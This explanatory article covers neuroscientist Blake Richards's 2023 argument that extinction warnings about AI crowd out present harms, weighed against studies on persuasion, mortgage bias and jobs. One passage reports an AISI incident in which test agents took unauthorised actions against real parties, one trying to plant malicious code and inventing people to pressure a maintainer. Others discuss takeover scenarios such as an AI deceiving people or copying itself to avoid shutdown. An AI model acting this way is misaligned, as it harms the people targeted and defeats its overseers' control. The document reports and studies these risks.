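# Blake Richards on Present AI Harms and AI Regulation

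## Blake Richards and the 2023 dispute over AI extinction warnings

Blake Richards is a neuroscientist and AI researcher at McGill University in Montreal. In 2023, after hundreds of scientists and executives declared the risk of human extinction from AI a global priority, he argued that ranking it so high would draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and mass surveillance. He accepted that extinction was possible and wanted some research on it to continue.

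Richards completed a degree in cognitive science and artificial intelligence at the University of Toronto, then went to Oxford for a doctorate in neuroscience. According to his LiNC Lab biography, he studied there how the connections between nerve cells change in frog embryos. He taught at Toronto from 2014 to 2019 and then moved to McGill, where he is an associate professor of computer science and of neurology and neurosurgery. He is also a core faculty member at Mila, the Quebec AI Institute.

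Richards studies how brains and artificial neural networks learn, and uses each to understand the other. In one of his 2026 papers, he and his co-authors built artificial networks with separate excitatory and inhibitory units, as the brain has, and trained them to recognise images under changing light. Using the inhibitory units to even out the networks' activity improved learning only when the error signals used to correct the networks were evened out too. Grabina (2026), in *Blake Richards wins Schmidt Sciences Polymaths Award*, reports that he won up to $2.5 million over five years for a newer project to build AI models of individual minds, which his team will train on brain scans and genomes as well as life histories and poetry.

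Richards is also a research scientist on Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team, as Grabina reported in September 2026. Google Research's profile of him, *Blake Richards*, lists his McGill post as part-time. The team's founder, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, is a Google vice president who wrote with Richards against the extinction warnings in 2023. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Blaise Agüera y Arcas*, the team does basic research on topics including neural computing, evolution and artificial life. Richards's published biographies don't say when he joined Google. In November 2023, Jon Krohn, the host of Super Data Science Podcast's *Universal Principles of Intelligence (Across Humans and Machines)* (2023), introduced him only by his McGill and Mila posts, and the dated papers on his Google profile are from 2025 and 2026. These details suggest that he probably joined after the dispute.

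### The two open letters

The dispute began with a letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The March 2023 letter called on AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories described a race to build systems that not even their makers could understand or reliably control. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter pleading for safer* adds that they did not want to end all AI development, and that laboratories were to use the pause to develop protocols for making powerful systems more accurate and trustworthy. A commentary from Brookings, the Washington think tank, highlights a longer-term fear in the letter, which asked whether to develop nonhuman minds that might one day "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace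 us". Over 1,000 experts signed, as Fortune (2023) reported, as did Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

The second text, released on 30 May by the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, was a single sentence stating that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. It did not request a pause, a law or money. More than 350 executives, researchers and academics signed it, according to Morozov's *The True Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The signatories included Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as Extra's *Fears of AI’s Existential Risks Are Overstated, Expert Says* (2023) noted. People at Google therefore disagreed about the statement, since Hassabis signed it and Agüera y Arcas wrote against it. This disagreement makes it harder to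 explain Richards's position by his later employer.

Yoshua Bengio signed both texts. He founded Mila, was then its scientific director, and shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. Three of the four people who answered the extinction statement in July 2023, including Richards, were members of Mila. Hinton had also begun to warn of extinction in May 2023, and Richards has called him a former professor and a real mentor.

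### What Richards said, and when

Richards had already expressed doubts before the letters, in a 2022 interview for The Inside View, a podcast about AI. He said he did not fear a runaway process in which AI systems build ever more capable successors, because he was not convinced that an AI good at writing code would be good at other things.

No comments by Richards have turned up from March to June 2023, when the letters appeared. McGill University's page for journalists, *Blake Richards*, lists nothing between a newspaper item from October 2022 and an essay from 18 July 2023. The list has only three entries, so he may well have commented elsewhere.

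*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay published in the magazine Noema in July, is the main document. Richards and Agüera y Arcas wrote it with Guillaume Lajoie, a mathematician at the Université de Montréal, and Dhanya Sridhar, a computer scientist there. The four also published a shorter version in The Economist, beside a piece by Bengio on the dangers. In September, Richards, Lajoie and Sridhar gave a joint interview to a member of the AI safety community who had been puzzled by the essay and wanted to understand it. The interviewer posted an account of the conversation on an online forum, partly quoting and partly paraphrasing them. The podcast with Krohn followed on 7 November.

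These sources differ in how well they show what Richards himself thinks. Four people had to agree on the essay's wording. The forum post often reports what "they" believe, and some of its sharper points are Sridhar's or Lajoie's. In 2023, Richards speaks at length and for himself only in the podcast.

Richards's known statements about the extinction warnings all date from 2023, and much has happened in AI since then. His closest known later work is a 2026 Current Biology article he co-wrote on AI's energy use and what engineers might learn from the more energy-efficient brain.

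### The quarrel with "global priority"

Richards and colleagues objected to the phrase "global priority" in the extinction statement, which they took to mean one of society's highest priorities. They argued only that extinction by superintelligent AI, which they defined as AI generally better than humans at almost any cognitive task, did not deserve that rank. They did not oppose research on the risk. They supported some of it, such as work on giving AI systems a sense of ethics or on detecting manipulative behaviour that no engineer intended, because it would be useful soon whatever happened later. They also granted that talk of a rogue superintelligence might help get politicians to notice AI safety at all, though they worried that such an emotive subject could backfire.

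In the September interview, Richards was more concrete about what the phrase implied to him. He drew a comparison with global warming, an issue that governments everywhere spend massive funds on, that every researcher has to think about, and that shapes regulation. He had no objection to conferences or funding bodies devoted to extinction, and he said he would have backed a statement that called extinction from AI something "researchers need to consider".

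That counterfactual shows how narrow his objection to the letters was. His sentence would have named the same danger as the published one, but as a concern for researchers rather than for the whole world. He thought AI researchers were about where climate scientists had been in the 1970s, before the data were clear, and said he would start to treat AI safety as a priority if the evidence became as clear as the climate evidence was by about 2000.

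Two months later, he said on the Super Data Science Podcast that extinction should not occupy more than "a small niche slice of research", and he described his gut reaction to calls for pouring resources into it as "Come on, really?" This doesn't contradict what he had said in September, since a niche can have its own conferences and funders, but he sounded less friendly to the field when speaking alone than he had in the forum post.

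The signatories may not have meant what Richards took them to mean. The phrase "a global priority" leaves room for others, so someone could sign the statement while caring just as much about biased software. Richards and his colleagues anticipated this reply. They acknowledged that many people worried about extinction also want action on more immediate risks, but answered that human attention is too limited to make everything a priority. Richards has a fair point about the wording, since governments spend heavily on pandemics and nuclear war, and the comparison encourages readers to imagine something similar for AI. But the statement doesn't require that reading, because it contains no specific demands and no indication of how much money or law the signatories had in mind.

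In September, Richards and his co-authors said they preferred the term "rogue AI takeover" to "existential risk", because they had seen the meaning of the broader term shift in conversation. Sridhar described people who begin with an AI pursuing goals of its own and then, when challenged, switch to a human organisation using a powerful AI. Lajoie complained that when he doubted extinction, people brought up other grave harms as though he had denied those too. Richards therefore disputes the claim about rogue AI, meaning a system that pursues its own goals against human wishes and beyond human control. He regards mass death through human misuse of AI, or through a badly built system, as a real possibility.

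This argument applies less well to the pause letter, which asked for a six-month halt in training rather than a place on the world's agenda. In September, Sridhar said that researchers did not agree on whether a pause would make AI safer. Richards added that limiting industrial development too early would have deprived people of much of the benefit of industrialisation, and that limiting AI now would have a similar effect.

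### Ethics and safety

Richards and his three co-authors observed that both letters were "conspicuously missing signatures" from leaders in AI ethics. The remark reflects a division between two research communities. AI ethics researchers mostly study the social harms of systems already in use, such as discrimination and surveillance, while AI safety researchers are more concerned with keeping control of advanced systems, including ones that do not exist yet. The four found this division odd because both groups want to reduce the risks of AI and see it benefit society.

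The essay treats the missing names as a sign that the letters lacked the ethics community's support and input. It leaves open whether the organisers had failed to ask the ethicists or the ethicists had declined, and only a failure to ask would be the letter-writers' fault.

The essay also criticises many in AI ethics for broadly dismissing progress in AI, which it says hinders a balanced discussion of the benefits. In September the three interviewees made a similar criticism, saying that the ethics community had focused too much on what models get wrong and had been unwilling to admit when some of them clearly gained new abilities. They were sympathetic to ethicists but made clear that they were not ethicists themselves and did not speak for them. Richards complained that the researchers who concentrate on extinction seemed uninterested in hearing from people with a different approach, such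 as one drawn from social science. The three described research on extinction risk as mostly technical, which surprised the interviewer because organisations worried about extinction often also call for better governance and warn about misuse.

According to the essay, polarisation also leaves people who belong to neither camp unheard. One example is Indigenous perspectives, which might suggest other ways for AI systems to represent the world. In September, Richards proposed countering the polarisation by amplifying moderate voices on both sides.

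Richards and colleagues allowed that most researchers who raise the alarm are sincere, but in the essay's harshest line they wrote that these researchers "have not considered the unintended consequences" of doing so in public. They gave no evidence for this, and it is a strange thing to assert of several hundred people. Bengio, at least, had thought about the issue by that autumn. In an interview with the journalist Garrison Lovely, he called the choice between AI ethics and AI safety a false one and argued, perhaps wrongly, that it is possible to have both.

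### Where he and Bengio part

Krohn had invited Richards on the podcast because of the two facing articles in The Economist, and he asked how Richards's view differed from that of people who fear extinction. Richards replied that the differences were "relatively small". He agreed that people could use AI for nefarious purposes. He also thought it possible, perhaps likely, that misaligned systems would before long do things nobody had anticipated, with very bad consequences. He disagreed with many people, and "to some extent" with Bengio, over whether a superintelligent rogue AI would wipe out or enslave all of humanity, which he called "a pretty wild hypothetical".

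Richards says the prospect of superintelligence is part of what frightens Bengio and Hinton, but it reassures him, because a system clever enough to look after its own survival would see that it depends on people and would cooperate with them. He is more afraid of dumb AI, such as the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which ends the world by following a simple rule. He thinks his colleagues are mistaken because most of those who voice fears of superintelligence trained purely in computer science and know little about how natural selection works. He told Krohn that he was not certain of this but was sure enough to sleep well.

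Richards and Bengio differ on only one risk, so the gap between them is small if measured by the number of risks on which they agree. But their views on that risk would determine whether they rank extinction from AI alongside nuclear war, and therefore whether they sign the statement. This account of the disagreement comes from Richards, and Bengio was not present when he gave it.

Some of what Bengio said in 2023 supports him. At the press conference for the pause letter, Bengio said he worried that powerful tools can have negative uses and that "society is not ready to deal with that". He conceded that six months would not be enough to find all the solutions. He also wanted the pause to lead to a better process for auditing large AI systems and verifying that they are safe for the public. In September, Richards, Lajoie and Sridhar suggested that the two camps jointly ask politicians for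 something close to this.

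## Why he thinks extinction warnings crowd out present harms

Richards's objection to "global priority" rests on an argument about how much a society can attend to at once. He never set it out as a list, but the Noema essay and the September interview together give these steps:

1. Extinction by rogue AI is very unlikely.
2. Attention, money and legislative time are finite, so a new priority displaces something else.
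3. A frightening risk takes a slot that a duller one needed.
4. Making extinction a global priority therefore costs more than it gains.

Richards and colleagues pointed out that governments pass only so many laws a year and that academics can't consider every risk to humanity at once. People also take cues from each other about what deserves attention, so public discussion tends to focus on one subject. They feared that concern about extinction by AI would draw attention away from climate change, pandemics and other AI risks. They compared extinction by AI with a large meteor strike, which could also end humanity but gets relatively little money because it is improbable.

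Richards made the third step clearest in September, when he talked about politicians. He thought they would remember only a few items from any conversation about AI, and he guaranteed that extinction would be one of them if anyone mentioned it. They would then forget something like a warning that today's models are biased and shouldn't be used in mortgage decisions. He used the mortgage example to illustrate how little politicians remember, and any other dull but useful warning would have made the same point.

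Richards, Lajoie and Sridhar described a second kind of damage, which doesn't depend on attention being limited. They said warnings about future models give the impression that present models are close to human ability, so companies may trust present models with work the models do badly. They held people who stress extinction partly responsible for the resulting harm.

### The biological case

Richards's reasons for thinking extinction unlikely come mostly from biology. In an essay, he and his colleagues disputed the assumption, held by some people who fear rogue AI, that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian period, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped to kill off three-quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than plants. Species destroy others by competing for resources, hunting or altering the environment,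 and the essay argued that AI acting on its own does none of these to people. On the Super Data Science Podcast, Richards added that natural selection mostly favours species that find a niche complementary to the others, and that two species fight for dominance only when they occupy the same niche. People and AI occupy different niches, because people produce the electricity and chips that AI needs, so he is confident that an intelligent AI would cooperate. The essay allows one exception: if machines ran everything from the mines to the data centres, a superintelligence might decide that people were superfluous.

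The argument about niches is a good answer to anyone who thinks that clever species always kill stupid ones, but it is weaker as a forecast. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio objects that mutually beneficial deals hold only while neither side is confident of defeating the other. He thinks an AI with a goal of self-preservation might try to control or get rid of people so that they could not switch it off. Depending on people would also give an AI a reason to keep them alive and working, but no reason to leave them free. Richards doubted that AI would enslave humanity, but the argument about niches does little to rule that out.

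An AI doesn't necessarily need robots, either. Häggström (2024) argues in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* that a rogue system could deceive people into doing its physical work. Richards and colleagues had considered this possibility and replied that the obvious defence is to tackle the manipulation that AI already makes possible, for instance by teaching people to recognise it. This is sensible, but it doesn't make successful manipulation by a superintelligence any less likely.

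### Pascal's wager and the missing number

Richards and colleagues saw the reasoning of Pascal's wager, which holds that people should believe in God even if his existence is doubtful because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving is eternal, in the case for prioritising extinction. If the importance of a risk is its probability multiplied by the harm it would cause, and extinction counts as infinite harm, then it outranks every ordinary problem at any probability above zero. They also doubted that many AI researchers accept this reasoning. They suggested that anyone who did should want to stop all AI research immediately or even bomb data centres, and most researchers want neither.

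The case for worrying about extinction doesn't need an infinite cost, however. As an illustration, count only the 8 billion people alive now:

- At a probability of 1%, expected deaths are 8 billion × 0.01 = 80 million.
- At a probability of one in a billion, expected deaths are 8 billion × 0.000000001 = 8.

The stakes are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the probability. These figures measure the danger, but the value of acting also depends on how much the action helps. If a worldwide effort removed one hundredth of the risk, it would save 800,000 expected lives in the first case and less than a tenth of a life in the second. Counting future generations would multiply all the figures by the same amount, so a smaller probability would justify the effort.

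Bengio makes essentially this reply. He cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm from AI at 5%, and says such probabilities are far too large for the argument to count as a Pascal's wager. In the illustration above, a 5% chance would mean 400 million expected deaths.

Richards would not accept the 5%. In September he complained that people worried about extinction attach baseless numbers to their beliefs, calculate with them, and then trust the result because it is numerical. He compared them to a palaeontologist trying to work out a dinosaur's colour from almost no evidence. An honest palaeontologist would admit that she doesn't know. Polling her colleagues for probabilities would make the answer look more credible without adding to what the field knows about the dinosaur.

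The analogy is a fair warning about surveys, and even Bengio says that expert polls alone are not enough to drive policy. But it also counts against Richards, because a palaeontologist who has no idea what colour a dinosaur was can't say it was very unlikely to be green. "Very unlikely" is still a probability, though a vague one, since people use it for both one chance in a hundred and one in a billion.

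Richards could answer that he is reasoning from how species interact rather than polling anyone, and that people sensibly call things unlikely every day without giving a figure. Both points are true, and they may justify doubting that extinction will happen. But they don't justify ranking extinction below pandemics or biased software, because that ranking depends on whether the chance is nearer to 1% or to one in a billion, and nothing in the biology settles that. The meteor comparison has the same problem, since it assumes that the two risks are about equally remote. Calling extinction "very unlikely" is therefore not enough to support his argument, which also depends heavily on whether the warnings displace other work.

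### Does the damage run only one way?

Richards and colleagues claimed that prioritising extinction may impair work on known harms, but that "the converse is not true". Limited attention can't explain this asymmetry, because attention to either risk leaves less for the other. If a parliamentary committee has ten hours for AI, each hour on biased software is an hour it can't spend on extinction. Frightening risks tend to push out dull ones, which would make the effect stronger in one direction but wouldn't remove it in the other.

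The claim needs the further premise that work on present harms also reduces the risk of extinction, while work on extinction does little for present harms. The authors assert the first half. They hoped that dealing with the probable dangers might prevent the improbable one. A tool that detects AI manipulation, for example, would help against human scammers now and perhaps against a rogue AI later. The second half is harder to defend, because they conceded that some research on extinction would bring immediate benefits. They said that nobody needs to mention extinction to justify such research. That may be true, but the research would bring those benefits whatever the researcher's motive. They also thought that some rules aimed at extinction would get in the way of rules aimed at present harms, which would give the second half some support.

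Brauner and Chan (2023), who had helped draft the extinction statement and collect signatures for it, argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that addressing present harms helps reduce extinction risk, and vice versa. In their view, the two share root causes: nobody knows how to design AI systems that reliably behave as intended, and competition pushes companies to release them without enough checks. One of their examples is an AI system meant to direct health care to the patients who needed it most. It used past spending as a stand-in for need, so it discriminated against Black patients, on whom hospitals had historically spent less. Brauner and Chan propose independent audits, human oversight of critical decisions, public control over computing power and data, and more money for safety and the study of social effects.

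Problems with the same cause may still need different remedies. Replacing the measure of need in a hospital's software would do little to control a superintelligence, and Brauner and Chan admit that the two kinds of work sometimes differ. Their proposals still count against the asymmetry claim, because people worried about extinction are asking for measures, such as audits, that would also help with bias.

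Bengio reports that people have asked him to stop talking about catastrophic risks because the subject takes up all the attention. He finds the request odd, since nobody tells climate campaigners to be quiet so that people can discuss child labour. He would understand it if his critics had a strong argument that catastrophe was impossible. The September interviewer asked Richards, Lajoie and Sridhar whether, by the same reasoning, people should deal with the immediate harms of climate change instead of cutting emissions. They replied that scientists understand emissions much better than they understand AI and agree on the remedy, whereas AI researchers disagree even about whether a pause would help. The distinction is reasonable, but it concerns how well founded the fear of extinction is rather than the limits of public attention.

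Häggström, who sympathizes mostly with AI safety, considers it an empirical question whether AI safety and AI ethics take attention from each other. If the total amount of attention is fixed, one field can gain only at the other's expense. But publicity for safety might persuade people that AI's effects matter generally, increasing the total and benefiting ethics too. He cites an early study by Erich Grunewald, who found that attention and resources for AI ethics grew substantially in the months after the two open letters. GPT-4 came out that same spring, so the letters may have had little to do with the growth.

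In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) also conclude that there is poor evidence that extinction warnings distract from present harms. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. In the version of the argument they reconstruct, talk of extinction feeds hype and lets technology executives dominate policy. Richards was worried about what politicians remember, so much of their criticism does not apply to him, though their doubt that attention is always zero-sum does.

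### What the experiments found

The most direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024, and registered their hypotheses in advance. The first experiment had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Each participant read five news headlines with short lead texts about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, except for a control group, which read nothing. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how great the impact would be.

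The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants still considered more likely than existential ones. The second experiment gave Richards some support, because people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of hypotheses, that difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it.

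Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are good evidence against the simple idea that hearing about extinction makes people care less about bias. They are weaker evidence against Richards's argument, because a legislator with time for only one AI bill has to leave something out. The experiments surveyed members of the public, who could rate every risk highly and had no budgets to divide or lobbyists to listen to. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, likewise counts the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effect on institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

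In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff emailed all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States about AI, varying the message at random (*In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024). Emails that told a story raised engagement, such as clicking on a link or signing up for a webinar, by 30% compared with emails that gave basic information about the organisation that sent them. One of the stories was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Social and ethical messages did as well as economic ones. None of the messages they describe was about extinction, so the study can't show whether extinction or present harms would get more attention. But it suggests that stories about present harms can engage politicians, and that a family refused a mortgage because of a biased model might stay in a politician's mind better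 than Richards feared.

Warnings about extinction may also hold people's attention less than he assumed. According to *From Catastrophic to Concrete* by Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who tested messages on 1,063 respondents, messages about existential risk have not produced sustained public mobilisation, and concern rises more when people hear about threats close to them, such as losing a job. If they are right, Richards had good tactical reasons for wanting campaigners to talk about present harms, but less reason to fear that extinction warnings would crowd those harms out.

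Legislators' actions since 2023 give his prediction little support. Swoboda and colleagues note that in 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of debate about AI and work in 33 parliaments, found that job displacement and insecure incomes made up 53.1% of the threats members discussed. The study covered only debate about work, so extinction had little chance to come up. Neither example shows what politicians would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

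### What would change his priorities

Richards and colleagues said extinction by rogue AI would become more pressing if certain checkpoints were reached, meaning visible steps that would have to come before it and at which people could intervene. One is the automation of the whole physical economy, including mines, power plants and chip factories. Another is governments building autonomous weapons capable of mass destruction or biological warfare. A third is the expansion of AI's infrastructure, since "data centers do not build themselves".

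Richards's comparison with the climate science of the 1970s is similar, since he was waiting for evidence as clear as the climate record of about 2000. But Bengio points out that laws and treaties can take years or decades to put in place, so a government that waits for clear evidence may act too late.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the checkpoints would work. A superintelligence, they argue, could hack into weapons systems or copy itself to avoid a shutdown, so people would have to act before building one. That would require recognising the danger in time and persuading competitors to stop, and no leading laboratory joined the pause that the 2023 letter requested. The difficulty of stopping in time is the more serious objection for Richards, because it doesn't assume superhuman powers.

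Richards and his co-authors expected robotics to advance far more slowly than software, which would keep the automated economy distant. Bengio agrees that robotics lags but thinks AI systems able to do research could speed it up. His argument offers a possible mechanism, not evidence that this has happened. Richards was already worried about the weapons checkpoint in 2023. On the Super Data Science Podcast, Krohn described how signal jamming in Ukraine gives armies a reason to build drones that fire without an operator. Such drones are still far from weapons of mass destruction, but Richards agreed that militaries everywhere would feel pressure to build them and said it kept him up at night.

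The clearest change by 2026 is in software agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. In September 2023, Richards expected AI to develop first as a collection of separate services and only later as agents. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running agents based on seven models on a hacking exercise in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs. In 10 of them, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

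AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules, although agents misbehaved in some of the other runs too. AISI could not say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or whether the agent always knew that its targets were real. Arghire (2026) reported in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic itself called the behaviour severe.

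The incident fits what Richards told Krohn in 2023, that misaligned systems would probably soon do harmful things nobody had anticipated. It also fits his belief that people can intervene, since a human reviewer stopped the worst attempt. But the agent did not need robots or weapons, because it tried to get a person to do what it could not, much as Häggström had described. AISI also warned that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Ten runs in a permissive test are much weaker evidence than the climate record of 2000, but Richards did not have this kind of evidence when he made the comparison.

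## The present harms he wants addressed

Richards and colleagues ended the Noema essay with a list of the risks they thought should come first: mass surveillance, the automation of creative and administrative work, the concentration of wealth and power, biased models, and badly designed systems in critical roles. "Perhaps foremost", they added, were people "misusing AI models to manipulate other humans". They didn't explain why manipulation came first. Elsewhere in the essay they gave slightly different lists, one with military misuse and another with cybersecurity and privacy.

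Richards and his co-authors meant harms that are possible with "existing and soon-to-exist technologies", including harms that had not yet happened. They said researchers had documented these risks well, but they gave hardly any figures themselves. Other people have since measured several of the harms, mostly in 2025 and 2026. Richards was not involved in that work.

### Manipulation

The essay mentions scammers who already use AI, image generators that can fake events, and systems that can pass for a person on the phone. It also warns that people may believe a chatbot's fluent falsehoods. The authors modelled their remedy on the fight against phishing, in which companies train staff to recognise fraudulent emails and install software to catch them. They wanted similar investment in AI literacy and in tools against manipulation.

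Whether this would work depends on how AI persuades people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. Models told simply to be persuasive moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a control group, and models told to rely on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.

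The models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. When told to use facts, one version of GPT-4o got 62% of its claims right, compared with 78% under other instructions. But lying didn't seem to explain the extra persuasion, because a model that the researchers told to make things up was no more persuasive.

A newer study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with skilled people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further than they did. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it tied with the debaters,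 who had by then practised against it.

These results make the comparison with phishing look doubtful. A phishing email usually contains a giveaway, such as a false address, that a trained reader can look for. In the 2026 experiments, people who heard more false claims were barely more likely to think their partner had made things up, and false claims persuaded about as well as true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. Teaching people to notice that they are talking to a machine would therefore probably do little by itself. But nobody in these experiments took a course in AI literacy, so better training might still help.

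The case for software is stronger. In the 2025 study, a language model with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and on a sample its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). So a tool that checks a chatbot's claims as it makes them looks feasible, though it wouldn't catch a misleading selection of true facts.

Most of the effect on opinion also wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The participants were paid volunteers who typically talked for 14 minutes, which few voters would do with a campaign's chatbot. A scammer, however, only needs the effect to last until the victim pays. In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to AI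 raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

### Bias

Richards's example of a dull but useful warning was that biased models shouldn't make mortgage decisions. A model trained on a lender's past decisions learns to imitate them, so if loan officers turned down Black applicants more often than equally creditworthy white ones, the model learns to do the same. Deleting race from the data may not help, because names, addresses and universities can hint at race.

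A language model can learn similar biases without being trained on loan files. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2025) suggest that it may absorb both open prejudice and statistical links between race and credit from its training text. They could not cleanly separate the two influences, but they saw signs that prejudice played a substantial part.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2025), Bowen, Stein and colleagues took 1,000 real American mortgage applications and made six versions of each, changing only the applicant's race and credit score. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants, and suggested interest rates about 0.35 percentage points higher. The gaps were wider for people with weak credit. For a borrower with a score of 654 and an average-sized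 loan, the researchers estimated the extra interest at about $35,700 over 30 years. Telling the model to "use no bias" closed the approval gap and cut the interest rate gap by 60%.

They ran that experiment in April 2024, and some later results look better. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 on 1,500 pairs of invented applications that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or white. Both work at the Bank of England but wrote in a personal capacity. Gemma 3 approved 27.27% of the applicants with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names. It treated the two applicants differently in only 22 pairs, approving the one with the white name in 12 and the one with the Black name in 10.

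An auditor who looked only at the decisions would pass this model. Tripathy and Buckmann also looked inside it, averaging the difference in its internal activity between the two applications in each pair. This difference, a kind of signal for race, grew through most of the model's layers and almost vanished in the last. When they added an amplified version of it to the middle layers, the model refused nearly all the white-named applicants it had approved before. Adding the opposite signal when the model processed Black-named applicants it had refused had little effect.

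A bank wouldn't tamper with its model like this by accident, but it might write a bad instruction. Tripathy and Buckmann had a second AI search for prompts that would disadvantage Black applicants without mentioning race. The most damaging was an instruction to favour people whose name and region matched those of the most successful past borrowers. Approval rates were 37.6% for white names and 10% for Black names. The weakest of the four prompts they list produced a gap of less than two percentage points.

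Newer models may appear fairer partly because some studies ask them an easier question. Cook and Kazinnik stated the applicant's race outright and asked five models for interest rates. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had the smallest average gap, at 0.05 percentage points against Black applicants. Tripathy and Buckmann used names instead, asked for approvals, and found the same model even-handed.

Biased models don't always disadvantage the groups that faced discrimination in the past, either. The Manhattan Institute (2026), an American think tank, reports that most models it tested chose women slightly more often than men for promotions, university places and loans. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, describes hiring experiments in which models rated women and people of colour above white men with the same qualifications. Richards was right that models can be biased, but a lender can't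 tell from history alone which group its model will disadvantage.

### Work and human flourishing

On the Super Data Science Podcast, Krohn said he was excited about a fully automated economy that would leave everyone well fed, educated and fulfilled. Richards thought it "would look a lot like a dystopia". He read out a passage he keeps in his office, in which the science fiction writer Robert Heinlein lists things a human being should be able to do, from changing a diaper to writing a sonnet, and ends "Specialization is for insects."

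Richards believes that people flourish when they do many different things and are under some pressure to do them. He said he feels worse when he does the same thing constantly. He also said that he was not generally a Marxist but that Marx had been right about alienation, the estrangement of workers from their work, which Richards connects with turning workers into specialised cogs. A fully automated economy might remove even those narrow tasks and leave people with too little to do.

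He wanted AI to supplement people instead, and was fairly confident it mostly would. Robots in factories and on farms, he expected, would still need a person nearby for unusual situations. He was more worried about intellectual and creative work, where AI can improve through scale, without the slow engineering a robot's hand requires. He hoped for tools that would make artists, writers, lawyers and office workers "a hundred times more productive" and leave them in their jobs.

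These two hopes are in tension. If every lawyer does a hundred times as much work, they can all keep their jobs only if clients want a hundred times as much legal work. Otherwise the tool replaces some lawyers while supplementing the rest.

Call centres are a useful early test because the work consists almost entirely of language. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs reports in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that global call centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In the firm's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, employment was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight.

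New workers may also be having a harder time. The Korean journalist 이 (2026) describes a Goldman Sachs report from August 2026 in *신입사원·콜센터가 위험하다* ("New recruits and call centres are at risk"). The bank found that job growth had slowed since the second half of 2022 in industries more exposed to AI automation, most clearly in countries such as Germany, Australia and the United States. The slowdown was especially noticeable in call centres and entry-level jobs. The timing makes it hard to attribute all of this to AI, since ChatGPT only came out in November 2022 and central banks were raising interest rates sharply.

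However, the Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that outsourcing in the Philippines, which employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, is still growing, though entry-level openings are weak there too. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, suggested to Fortune (2026) that this may be because software that smooths over language differences makes it easier to hire people in other countries. An early AI translation feature on eBay raised international exports by 17.5%. AI could therefore shrink call centres overall while moving some of the remaining work to Manila.

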